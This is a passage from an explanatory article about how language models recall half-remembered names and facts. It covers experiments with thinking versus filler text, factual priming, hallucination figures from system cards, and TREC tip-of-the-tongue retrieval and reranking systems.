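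Repeating a filler sentence that contains no information raised accuracy by about 6 points on one set and 10 on the other. To test whether the model did better only because its developers had trained it more in thinking mode, the researchers wrote the sentence just once. The model did consistently worse than with the long version, so the length of the filler matters.

In one example, the question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. With thinking, it gave the right year, 2018, although its thinking only restated the question and planned a search that it couldn't carry out. The long filler also led to 2018, and the single sentence led to a wrong answer. (Since 2019 is only a year out, this is also the kind of question on which a model could be right by luck.)

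On SimpleQA Verified, pass@k improved as the filler text grew to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens.

For a single answer, filler seems to account for most of the benefit of thinking, though the comparison is approximate because the figures for ordinary thinking come from slightly smaller sets of questions (975 and 961). Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the gain to the content of the thinking. They judge mainly by pass@k, and no amount of filler matched real thinking on that measure. The extra computation may therefore be enough for names the model can almost recall, while harder ones need something more.

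### The tenth king of Nepal

The researchers found few chains of deduction in what the model had written. It mostly listed possible answers, described searches it might run and recalled facts related to the question. They suspected the related facts were helping.

The idea resembles an older theory of human memory by the psychologists Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus, in which thinking of one concept partly activates related concepts and makes them easier to retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues call the equivalent effect in models "factual priming".

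In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" Without thinking, it wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev.

The obvious problem is that the list contains the answer. If the model has already written that Birendra was the tenth king, its final answer only copies that line. The researchers therefore cleaned up the thinking in three stages:

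1. A language model extracted every self-contained fact from the text and left out plans and remarks about the question.
2. A second pass removed facts that the question already stated.
3. A third pass removed any statement that linked the answer to the question. The researchers ran it once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model had given, since the two could differ.

They then switched thinking off and gave the model the question with the remaining facts, which listed the first nine kings but left out the line about the tenth. The model named Birendra. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king instead.

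On both sets of questions, facts from the model's own thinking improved pass@k considerably more than filler of the same length, even with thinking switched off. When the researchers replaced the model's thinking with a list of these facts, results on EntityQuestions matched those of full thinking with far less text.

The third pass left in some statements that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, so the model may have picked up the name from those. To check this, the researchers deleted every fact that mentioned the answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still clearly more than the filler did. Some of the benefit therefore comes from having the right name in the list, and some from facts that don't include it.

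The king is an unusually favourable case because the nine names form a sequence, and the tenth probably often follows them in text about Nepal's monarchy. GPT-4's trick with Bible verse numbers worked similarly. A half-remembered actor belongs to no numbered list, although the cast of a film or the panel of a talk show can help in much the same way.

### When the thinking contains a false fact

A model recalls the helpful facts from the same parameters as the answer, so those facts may be wrong too. Gekhman and colleagues had a version of Gemini with web search check the facts in 100 samples of thinking per question. They called a sample clean if every fact in it was right and hallucinated if at least one was wrong. They left out samples with no facts or with facts that Gemini couldn't confirm or refute. They checked 20 of the verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them.

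| Set of questions | Right answers after clean thinking | Right answers after partly false thinking |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These figures pool all the questions, which exaggerates the harm. A model with little information about a subject tends to get both the related facts and the answer wrong, even if neither error causes the other.

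The researchers therefore compared clean and partly false thinking within the same question. They used only questions with at least ten samples of each kind and dropped those the model always got right or always got wrong. They plotted accuracy after partly false thinking against accuracy after clean thinking and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean no difference. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, so most of the pooled gap seems to reflect how hard the questions were.

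Even these slopes are weaker evidence than they look. Accuracy estimated from as few as ten samples is noisy, and this noise flattens a fitted line whether or not false facts do harm. A poor start to the thinking might also cause both the false fact and the wrong answer. A cleaner test would insert a false fact into otherwise good thinking and measure how often the answer changed.

Choosing among samples gave a modest improvement. Expected accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 27.9% to 30.2% when the researchers counted only samples whose thinking recalled facts, and to 31.3% when all those facts also had to be correct. On EntityQuestions, the same two filters raised it from 56.9% to 58.4% and then to 59.8%. The simulation used a search engine to check the facts, and a chatbot with a search engine could simply look up the answer. The researchers suggest rewarding models during training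 for thinking that recalls correct facts.

### How thinking might find Jerry O'Connell

In an invented example, a model that thinks about the O'Connell query before answering might start from "games and money" and write down Drew Carey. It might then turn to the talk show, recall that *The View* and *The Talk* both have mostly female panels, and rule out *The View* because of the remark about Whoopi Goldberg. It could then list the two men on the panel of *The Talk*, which would give it three names to compare.

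| Candidate | An actor? | One of two men on the panel? | Games and money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew Carey | Yes | No | Yes, *The Price Is Right* |
| Akbar Gbajabiamila | No, a former American football player | Yes | Possibly, *American Ninja Warrior*, a contest with a cash prize |
| Jerry O'Connell | Yes | Yes | Partly, *Pictionary* |

O'Connell fits best. Most of the steps follow the order of ordinary text, from a programme to its hosts and from a name to an occupation. The model never has to go straight from the description to the name, the step the reversal curse blocks. In ShadowBench, models often wrote out a hidden name while thinking, and telling one model not to do this sharply reduced its accuracy.

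The procedure can still fail. If the model doesn't recall *The Talk*, it won't list O'Connell and will choose Carey because it has no other candidate. If it wrongly writes that Carey used to sit on the panel, he will seem to fit every clue. And if it requires a match for the casino commercials, which the asker may have misremembered, it could reject the right man.

### Why models don't recall their best by default

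Developers mostly train models to think by rewarding them for correct answers in mathematics and programming. The kind of thinking that helps solve an equation may not help a model search its memory. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, give the example of Australia's capital. Someone might recall Canberra by running through the country's big cities and then thinking of purpose-built capitals, rather than by deducing the answer.

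The researchers gave four models quiz questions from TriviaQA, real Google queries from Natural Questions, and competition mathematics. They then added "think step-by-step" to the prompt, which shouldn't help if a model already thought as well as it could. For three of the models, they also forced the thinking to be empty.

| Model | Quiz, empty thinking | Quiz, ordinary thinking | Quiz, with the added words | Maths, ordinary thinking | Maths, with the added words |
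|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | – | 90.8% | 91.5% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% | 55.1% | 56.1% | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% | 12.7% | 12.8% | 64.9% | 64.3% |

Thinking itself made the biggest difference. Across the quiz questions and the Google queries, the three models scored 6.9 points lower on average when their thinking was empty. The added words raised recall by only 0.8 points on average, though every model improved on both sets.

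Ma and Hewitt conclude that models already reason as well as they can on mathematics by default, but not on recall questions. The results for the three open models fit this, since their maths scores fell slightly, but those for GPT-5.2 don't, because its maths score rose by 1.2 points, at least as much as its recall score. The added words may just have made GPT-5.2, the strongest model, think more in general.

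The researchers then trained GPT-OSS-20B to recall facts better, using reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions. An answer earned 1 point if it matched the correct one exactly, half a point if it only contained the correct one, and nothing otherwise, with a small deduction for the wrong format. The researchers did not reward particular ways of thinking.

Accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It also rose on two sets the model had not practised on, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. (By exact match, the TriviaQA score rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that increase probably came from learning to answer in a short phrase.) Ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own successful thinking raised TriviaQA accuracy only to 63.8%.

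On SimpleQA, the score rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. A model of this size probably never stored most of the obscure facts in that test, so better recall can't produce them.

The training didn't make the model's thinking look any cleverer. The average length of the thinking grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and where the trained model succeeded and the original failed, it often just stated the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt say the trained model sometimes seems only to guess better after a brief thought. Like the filler experiment, this suggests that whatever helps a model reach a name need not be visible in what it writes.

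Their reward also scored "I don't know" the same as a wrong name. Such training may both improve recall and encourage guessing.

### More wrong answers about people in 2025

A well-known set of results from OpenAI seems to contradict all this. In April 2025, the company released two models trained to think, o3 and o4-mini, and published a system card, a report on their safety tests (OpenAI, 2025). Both models gave more wrong answers than o1, an earlier thinking model, on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts.

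The first two columns of figures below come from OpenAI. The last two are calculated from them, on the assumption that OpenAI's figures are shares of all the questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No definite answer | Share of definite answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because it is smaller and knows less. More surprisingly, for every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 but also 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false, but said that more research was needed to find the cause.

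All three models think, so these results don't show that thinking causes false answers. The models differ in training, and o3 was apparently much less likely to decline to answer. The pattern was also weaker on SimpleQA, where o3 gave 51% wrong answers and o1 gave 44%. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result justified dozens of headlines.

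OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives SimpleQA results without web search. The thinking version of GPT-5 answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly, while the fast version answered 46% correctly and 47% wrongly. For o3, the figures were 54% and 46%. The two GPT-5 versions are separate models, so comparing them is less clean than switching thinking on and off in one model. OpenAI has since retired both, and its later system cards report hallucinations with other tests.

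The thinking version also made fewer than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 in long answers, with or without web access. Some of those answers were biographies of notable people, but the questions supplied the names. The test therefore measured whether the model could describe a named person, which is easier than naming a person from a description.

The evaluations in the 2026 cards are even less like PersonQA. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports errors on three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations, with the greatest improvement at very low thinking settings. That fits Gekhman and colleagues'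 finding that more capable models depend less on thinking to recall what they have stored.

The trade-off seen in o3 persists in Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

For the best current models, thinking beyond a high level adds little. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 gets 77% of the AA-Omniscience questions right at its "high" effort setting, 78% at the next setting and 79% at the highest. It gives 12 or 13 wrong answers per 100 questions at all three. In September 2026, before the test was revised, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up. These results only compare high effort with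 even higher effort, so they don't show what the models would lose without any thinking.

### What each explanation predicts

If a model never learned a fact, thinking shouldn't help it answer, except through an occasional good inference. The gains at 100 tries are therefore evidence against missing knowledge as the explanation for a substantial number of questions. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that leading models could recall 10% to 20% of facts only with thinking. Missing knowledge is a better explanation for very small models. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained less than a point from thinking on the quiz questions, as we would expect of a model that knows few facts.

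The reversal curse implies that thinking should help more with reverse questions than with direct ones, because it lets a model write down a name and then check the facts that follow from it. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking improved GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. If we add these gains to the scores without thinking given earlier, the gap between the two directions shrinks from about 9 points to about 2.

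Thinking did less to close the gap between rare and popular facts. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, which would reduce a 21-point gap to about 12 or 13. So thinking seems to largely overcome the problem of direction, but models still fail to recall many rare facts that they have stored.

It's less clear whether thinking helps when a model picks a better-known name over the right one. Thinking lets the model check the famous candidate against the clues and reject him. But once the model has written "Drew Carey", every later token depends partly on that name, and the model may produce reasons why he fits. Neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Ma and Hewitt compare how famous the right and wrong names were, so their results don't show whether thinking helps in these cases. A researcher could test this by taking questions that a model answers with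 a famous wrong name, turning thinking on and counting how often the model still gives that name.

The guessing explanation predicts that thinking alone won't teach a model to say "I don't know", because that depends on what developers reward. The prediction held for o3, and even more clearly for the two small OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared. Both models think before answering and were right about equally often, but only one often declined to answer.

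## Does the model pick the right name when candidates are put before it?

A chatbot with a search engine can fetch a list of people who might fit the description and choose one, instead of recalling the name. This makes the task more like multiple choice, but the list may contain a thousand names, and the right one may not be among them.

### Search first, then reorder

Most systems that identify half-remembered things work in two stages. A search program searches millions of Wikipedia articles and returns up to about 1,000 candidates. A language model then compares the candidates with the description and moves the most likely ones to the top. Researchers call this second stage reranking. The model doesn't do the search as well because reading millions of articles for every question would take too long.

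The first stage often uses keyword search, which favours articles that share words with the question, especially rare words. The alternative, dense search, uses a neural network to turn the question and each article into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the articles whose numbers are closest to the question's. Dense search can connect "film" with "movie", but the numbers may not preserve the one detail that matters.

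Phanse, Liu and Cohan describe a typical second stage in *Yale NLP at TREC 2024*. GPT-4o mini scored 1,000 candidates from 1 to 10, in batches of 20. It then ranked the best 100 in five groups of 20, and the top four from each group went into a final round. The researchers kept the groups small because the model performed worse on longer lists and began to repeat variations of the same name.

### How the contests score a ranking

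Recall at 1,000 is the share of questions for which the right article appears anywhere in the first 1,000 results. It ignores the article's position, so the TREC contests mainly use a measure called NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). When there is one right answer, at rank *r*,

NDCG = 1 / log<sub>2</sub>(*r* + 1)

and the score is 0 if the answer isn't in the first 1,000. Suppose that a system ranks Drew Carey first, Akbar Gbajabiamila second and Jerry O'Connell third. Its score for that question is 1 / log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 0.5. It would be 1 if O'Connell came first, 0.63 if he came second and 0.10 if he came thousandth.

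The contest score is the average over all questions. An average of 0.5 could mean that the right answer always came third, or that it came first on half the questions and was missing from the rest. The average reciprocal rank, which averages 1/*r* where *r* is the right answer's rank, gives more weight to first place. O'Connell's third place would score 0.33.

### The 2024 contest

*Overview of the TREC 2024 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track*, by Arguello, Bhargav and colleagues, reports results on 600 questions. Real requests for films from an online forum made up 150 of these. A language model wrote the other 450, with 150 each about films, celebrities and landmarks. The organisers supplied two simple search programs as baselines.

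| System | Recall at 1,000 | NDCG | Average reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (baseline) | 51.7% | 0.148 | 0.085 |
| Dense search (baseline) | 74.5% | 0.238 | 0.143 |
| Best team, before reranking | 92.5% | 0.700 | 0.642 |
| Best team, after reranking | 92.5% | 0.816 | 0.791 |

In its notes, published by NIST, the team calls the reranker "RankG4o", which presumably means GPT-4o. The Yale system with GPT-4o mini came fourth, at 0.605. Reranking can't add candidates, so recall stayed the same, but the right answer moved up the list. The reciprocal ranks imply that the right answer came first for at most 64% of questions before reranking and at least 66% afterwards. The real improvement was probably larger.

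The winning reranker saw only the titles of the top 100 articles, so to prefer one actor's name to another's, it had to use what it had stored about each actor. This is good evidence that a model can recognise the right name in a long list. But as in the multiple-choice tests, the model could start from each name and check whether the facts fit the description, so it may still have lacked a link from the description to the name.

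Two features of the contest probably improved GPT-4o's results. It had helped to draw up the list by suggesting titles from memory and writing 20 search queries for each question, so it could have recalled some of the right answers without seeing the list. GPT-4o also wrote the 450 artificial questions, and a model asked to describe someone will tend to use details it strongly associates with that person. The artificial question about John Cusack, for instance, mentions an actor who held a boombox over his head and later played a hitman at a high-school reunion. Those details are far more distinctive than anything in the O'Connell query.

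Most systems did much better on the artificial questions than on the forum ones. The forum is public, so its questions and answers may be in the models' training text. Only the organisers could say with confidence that their system had never trained on them.

### Photographs of half-remembered people

In 2025 the organisers added 150 questions from people who really had forgotten a name or title. Arguello and colleagues collected them from assessors at NIST in four steps:

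1. The assessor saw a picture and said whether they recognised the subject. If not, they moved on to another picture.
2. If they recognised it, they said whether they could recall the name.
3. If they couldn't, they wrote a description. A progress bar turned from red to yellow at 200 characters and green at 300, to encourage detail.
4. They saw the subject's Wikipedia page and confirmed whether it was the one they had in mind.

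A description counted only if the assessor confirmed the match. The organisers prepared 1,946 pictures of celebrities, leaving out any with more than one person, and ended up with 53 valid celebrity descriptions. The assessors also wrote 47 about landmarks and 50 about films.

The full set of 622 questions also included 172 forum requests for films and 300 artificial questions on 50 kinds of subject, from cheeses to cloud types. The best entry scored 0.682 and had the right article in its first 1,000 results for 90.5% of questions. The three baselines scored 0.170, 0.103 and 0.051.

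The 2025 contest had different questions and about twice as many Wikipedia articles to search, so the drop from 0.816 to 0.682 doesn't mean that systems got worse.

On average, the forum requests for films were hardest. The assessors' questions included more easy ones, on which most systems scored close to the maximum. Zhou, Mehta and Miyaguchi (2026), in *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025*, give figures for their own best system:

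| Source of the questions | Recall at 1,000 | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 89% | 0.65 |
| Film forum | 59% | 0.32 |
| Language models | 57% | 0.37 |

Artificial questions aren't always easier than human ones. The organisers chose the subjects of the 2025 artificial questions at random from Wikipedia, so many were obscure. The assessors could describe only things they recognised on sight, so their subjects tended to be famous. People who post on a forum have often already searched without success, so the questions they ask tend to be hard. Chatbot users' questions are probably somewhere between the assessors' and the forum posters' in difficulty.

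### Recalling a name and choosing one

Zhou and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash in two ways on the same questions. In one entry, the model named up to 20 Wikipedia articles from memory. In another, it reordered a list of up to 1,020 articles, which combined those articles with the results of a keyword search and a dense search.

| System | Right article in first 10 | Right article in first 1,000 |
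|---|---|---|
| Gemini, from memory | 34.6% | 35.1% |
| Dense search alone | 14.5% | 55.0% |
| Combined list, reordered by Gemini | 43.4% | 65.6% |

Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a thousand candidates helped, but less than one might expect. For about a third of the questions where the right article was available, Gemini didn't put it in the first ten. When models had only four options, they recognised a much larger share of the words they had failed to produce, but a thousand candidates include many more plausible wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a small, fast model from 2025, and a stronger current model would probably do better at both tasks.

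The reranker's size made a large difference. On 100 questions from an earlier set, reranking with Gemma 3 27B raised the average reciprocal rank of a keyword search from 0.30 to 0.51. The 1-billion-parameter version lowered it to 0.09, even though it had the text of the articles. A weak model can therefore move the right answer down a list when it started near the top.

Zhou and colleagues also tried ranking prominent articles higher, using the links between pages to measure prominence. This wasn't effective, perhaps because people seldom forget the names of the biggest stars.

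A model's memory can still supply names that a search ranks too low. The best 2025 entry came from a Ricoh research centre in Beijing. *SRCB at TREC 2025*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, compares two versions of their system. The first searched Wikipedia and reranked the results. The second replaced the candidates at ranks 11 to 20 with names that DeepSeek-R1 produced from memory, then reranked the top 20.

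This raised NDCG from 0.646 to 0.670, so search and memory work best together. Recall at 1,000 rose by only about six questions out of 622, so most of the NDCG gain probably came from names that the search had found but ranked too low to reach the final reranker.

### Rewriting the description before the search

A half-remembered description makes a poor search query because it is long and full of remarks such as "I think" and "my wife thinks I'm crazy". In *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking*, a small language model, Mistral 7B, rewrites the description as a short list of keywords for a keyword search. On one set of mostly artificial questions, recall at 1,000 rose from 77% to 83%.

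The researchers also sorted 100 questions from the 2025 contest by type and counted how often the right article appeared in the first 1,000 results.

| Type of question | Questions | Found with original wording | Found after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual or descriptive | 54 | 20 | 28 |
| Several constraints | 34 | 18 | 21 |
| Contains a false memory | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Simple | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The largest relative improvement is on false memories, but it amounts to two questions, and the loss on simple questions is one question. The totals are also uncertain, because three repeat runs on 100 sampled questions found 70, 71 and 75 right articles, compared with 57 here.

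Rewriting probably wouldn't help much with the O'Connell query. The instructions require the model to remove expressions of doubt, so "for casinos maybe" would become "casino", and an uncertain memory would look certain. They also require it to drop most exclusions, which would remove the remark about Whoopi Goldberg.

Most importantly, the model must not guess at anything the asker didn't mention. The researchers found that it reworded about 95% of indirect references, such as "the author of *1984*", and replaced only about 1% with a name. It would therefore be unlikely to turn "a talk show with several women" into *The Talk*, the title that would help the search most. Allowing guesses would help when they were correct, but a wrong guess such as *The View* would send the search to the wrong hosts.

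Removing expressions of doubt may help less than early tests suggested. In *Hedge Removal, Query Drift, and the Simulation Gap in Tip-of-the-Tongue Retrieval*, Sotic and Kamps found that it raised NDCG by 25.4% on a set of mostly artificial questions. On the 2025 contest questions, it raised NDCG by only 2.7%, which could be due to chance, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2025). Sotic and Kamps warn that developers who tune their systems on artificial questions may be fitting them to the way language models imitate forgetfulness.

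They also found that keyword search put the right article in its first 100 results for only 32% of the contest questions. Even a perfect reranker that saw only those 100 results could not pick the right article for the other 68%.

### When a clue is false or nobody wrote it down

The answer to one of the 2024 forum requests is *Tommy Boy*. The asker describes a student who runs to a classroom building, pulls at a locked door and sits down in front of it. Someone else then opens the other door, and the student looks around to check that nobody saw his mistake. The asker isn't sure whether the scene comes from a film or the opening credits of a television programme.

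The asker may remember every detail of the scene correctly, but a plot summary has little reason to mention the door. Li and colleagues found that their reranker often failed because the Wikipedia article didn't contain what the asker remembered. The reranker also read only the beginning of each article, so it could have missed details further down. A model might have learned about the door from a review or a fan site, which is one advantage of memory over a search limited to Wikipedia. Neither method can use the scene if nobody has described it in text.

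A different problem is that false clues can match the wrong article well. A 2025 forum request describes "a black and white unknown charlie chaplin sort of movie" in which two people in a horse costume escape on a bicycle. The answer is *Another Fine Mess*, which stars Laurel and Hardy. The asker mentioned Chaplin only as a comparison, but a keyword search will favour pages that mention him.

If a system requires every clue to match, the risk of rejecting the right person grows with the number of clues. With five clues, each with an independent 10% chance of being false, the chance that all five are true is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. A system that requires a perfect match will therefore reject the right person 41% of the time. Allowing one mismatch reduces this to about 8%, but also lets more wrong people through.

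Li and colleagues tried to train their search program to have this tolerance. They made extra copies of the example questions and replaced one clue in some copies with a misleading one, so the program could practice finding the right article despite a false clue. They don't report how much this step contributed by itself.

### Agents that keep searching

The contest systems mostly searched once and ranked what they found. An agent can use the results of one search to decide what to search for next. For the O'Connell query, it could follow the same steps as in the earlier example of thinking, from the panel to *The Talk* and then to its hosts, but look up each name instead of recalling it.

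BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests this kind of persistence. Its questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. At launch, OpenAI's Deep Research agent answered about half of them. Steel, a company that makes browser tools for agents, now lists GPT-5.6 Sol first, with 92.2%, and GPT-6 Astra second.

Sol's 92.2% may come from several agents working together. Steel's notes also give Sol a score of 90.4%, and LLM Reference, a model comparison site, lists single-agent and multi-agent results separately. Astra's score is for a single agent, which may be why OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* could call the model state of the art at browsing. As of November 2026, LLM Reference also lists 86.6% for DeepReinforce's Ornith-1.5-397B.

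Scores depend on the search tools as well as the model. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, ran BrowseComp with four search providers and limits of 1, 5 or 25 rounds of searching. Its best result in August 2026 was 89.0%, from Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search engine and the 25-round limit.

These scores show that agents can now find very obscure answers. They are weaker evidence of how well agents identify half-remembered people, because BrowseComp's clues are precise and true. An agent that finds someone who fits every clue can stop searching with some confidence. When the clues are half-remembered, a wrong person may fit all of them even though the right one doesn't. BLUR, the earlier test built from tip-of-the-tongue questions, is closer to this problem, but its published scores are from early 2025.

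### Asking the person who half-remembers

An agent could also ask the user a question, as a human helper would almost at once, but the TREC contests didn't allow it. From 2023 to 2025, each system received one description and returned one list, according to slides from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII). In the 2026 contest at NTCIR, a similar series based in Japan, systems must also return a ranked list in reply to a single request.

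A good question can make up for a false memory. In the earlier example with actors A and B, a false clue left A, the wrong man, ahead by 500 to 160. If the asker's answer to the next question fits B more than about three times as well as it fits A, B takes the lead again.

The best question for a chatbot to ask may be one whose answer the user only has to recognise. Someone who can't recall a talk show's title may still know it when the chatbot asks, "Was it *The Talk*?" Asking "What was the programme called?" would only give them another name to recall besides the person's.

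*InteractComp* (2025) tests whether search agents ask the user for clarification when a question is ambiguous. Experts wrote 210 such questions, each with a right answer and a similar wrong one that the agent can tell apart only by asking. Over 15 months, models' search performance improved about sevenfold, but they hardly got better at resolving ambiguity by asking. The models tested are at least a year old, so current ones may ask more readily.

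Researchers are building more tests of this kind. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) introduces one, DiscoBench, and criticises most earlier tests of ambiguous questions for focusing on the answer and leaving out the conversation with the user. Questions about a half-remembered person are difficult partly because they are ambiguous, but also because the asker may answer a clarifying question wrongly. An agent therefore needs to treat the reply as another uncertain clue.
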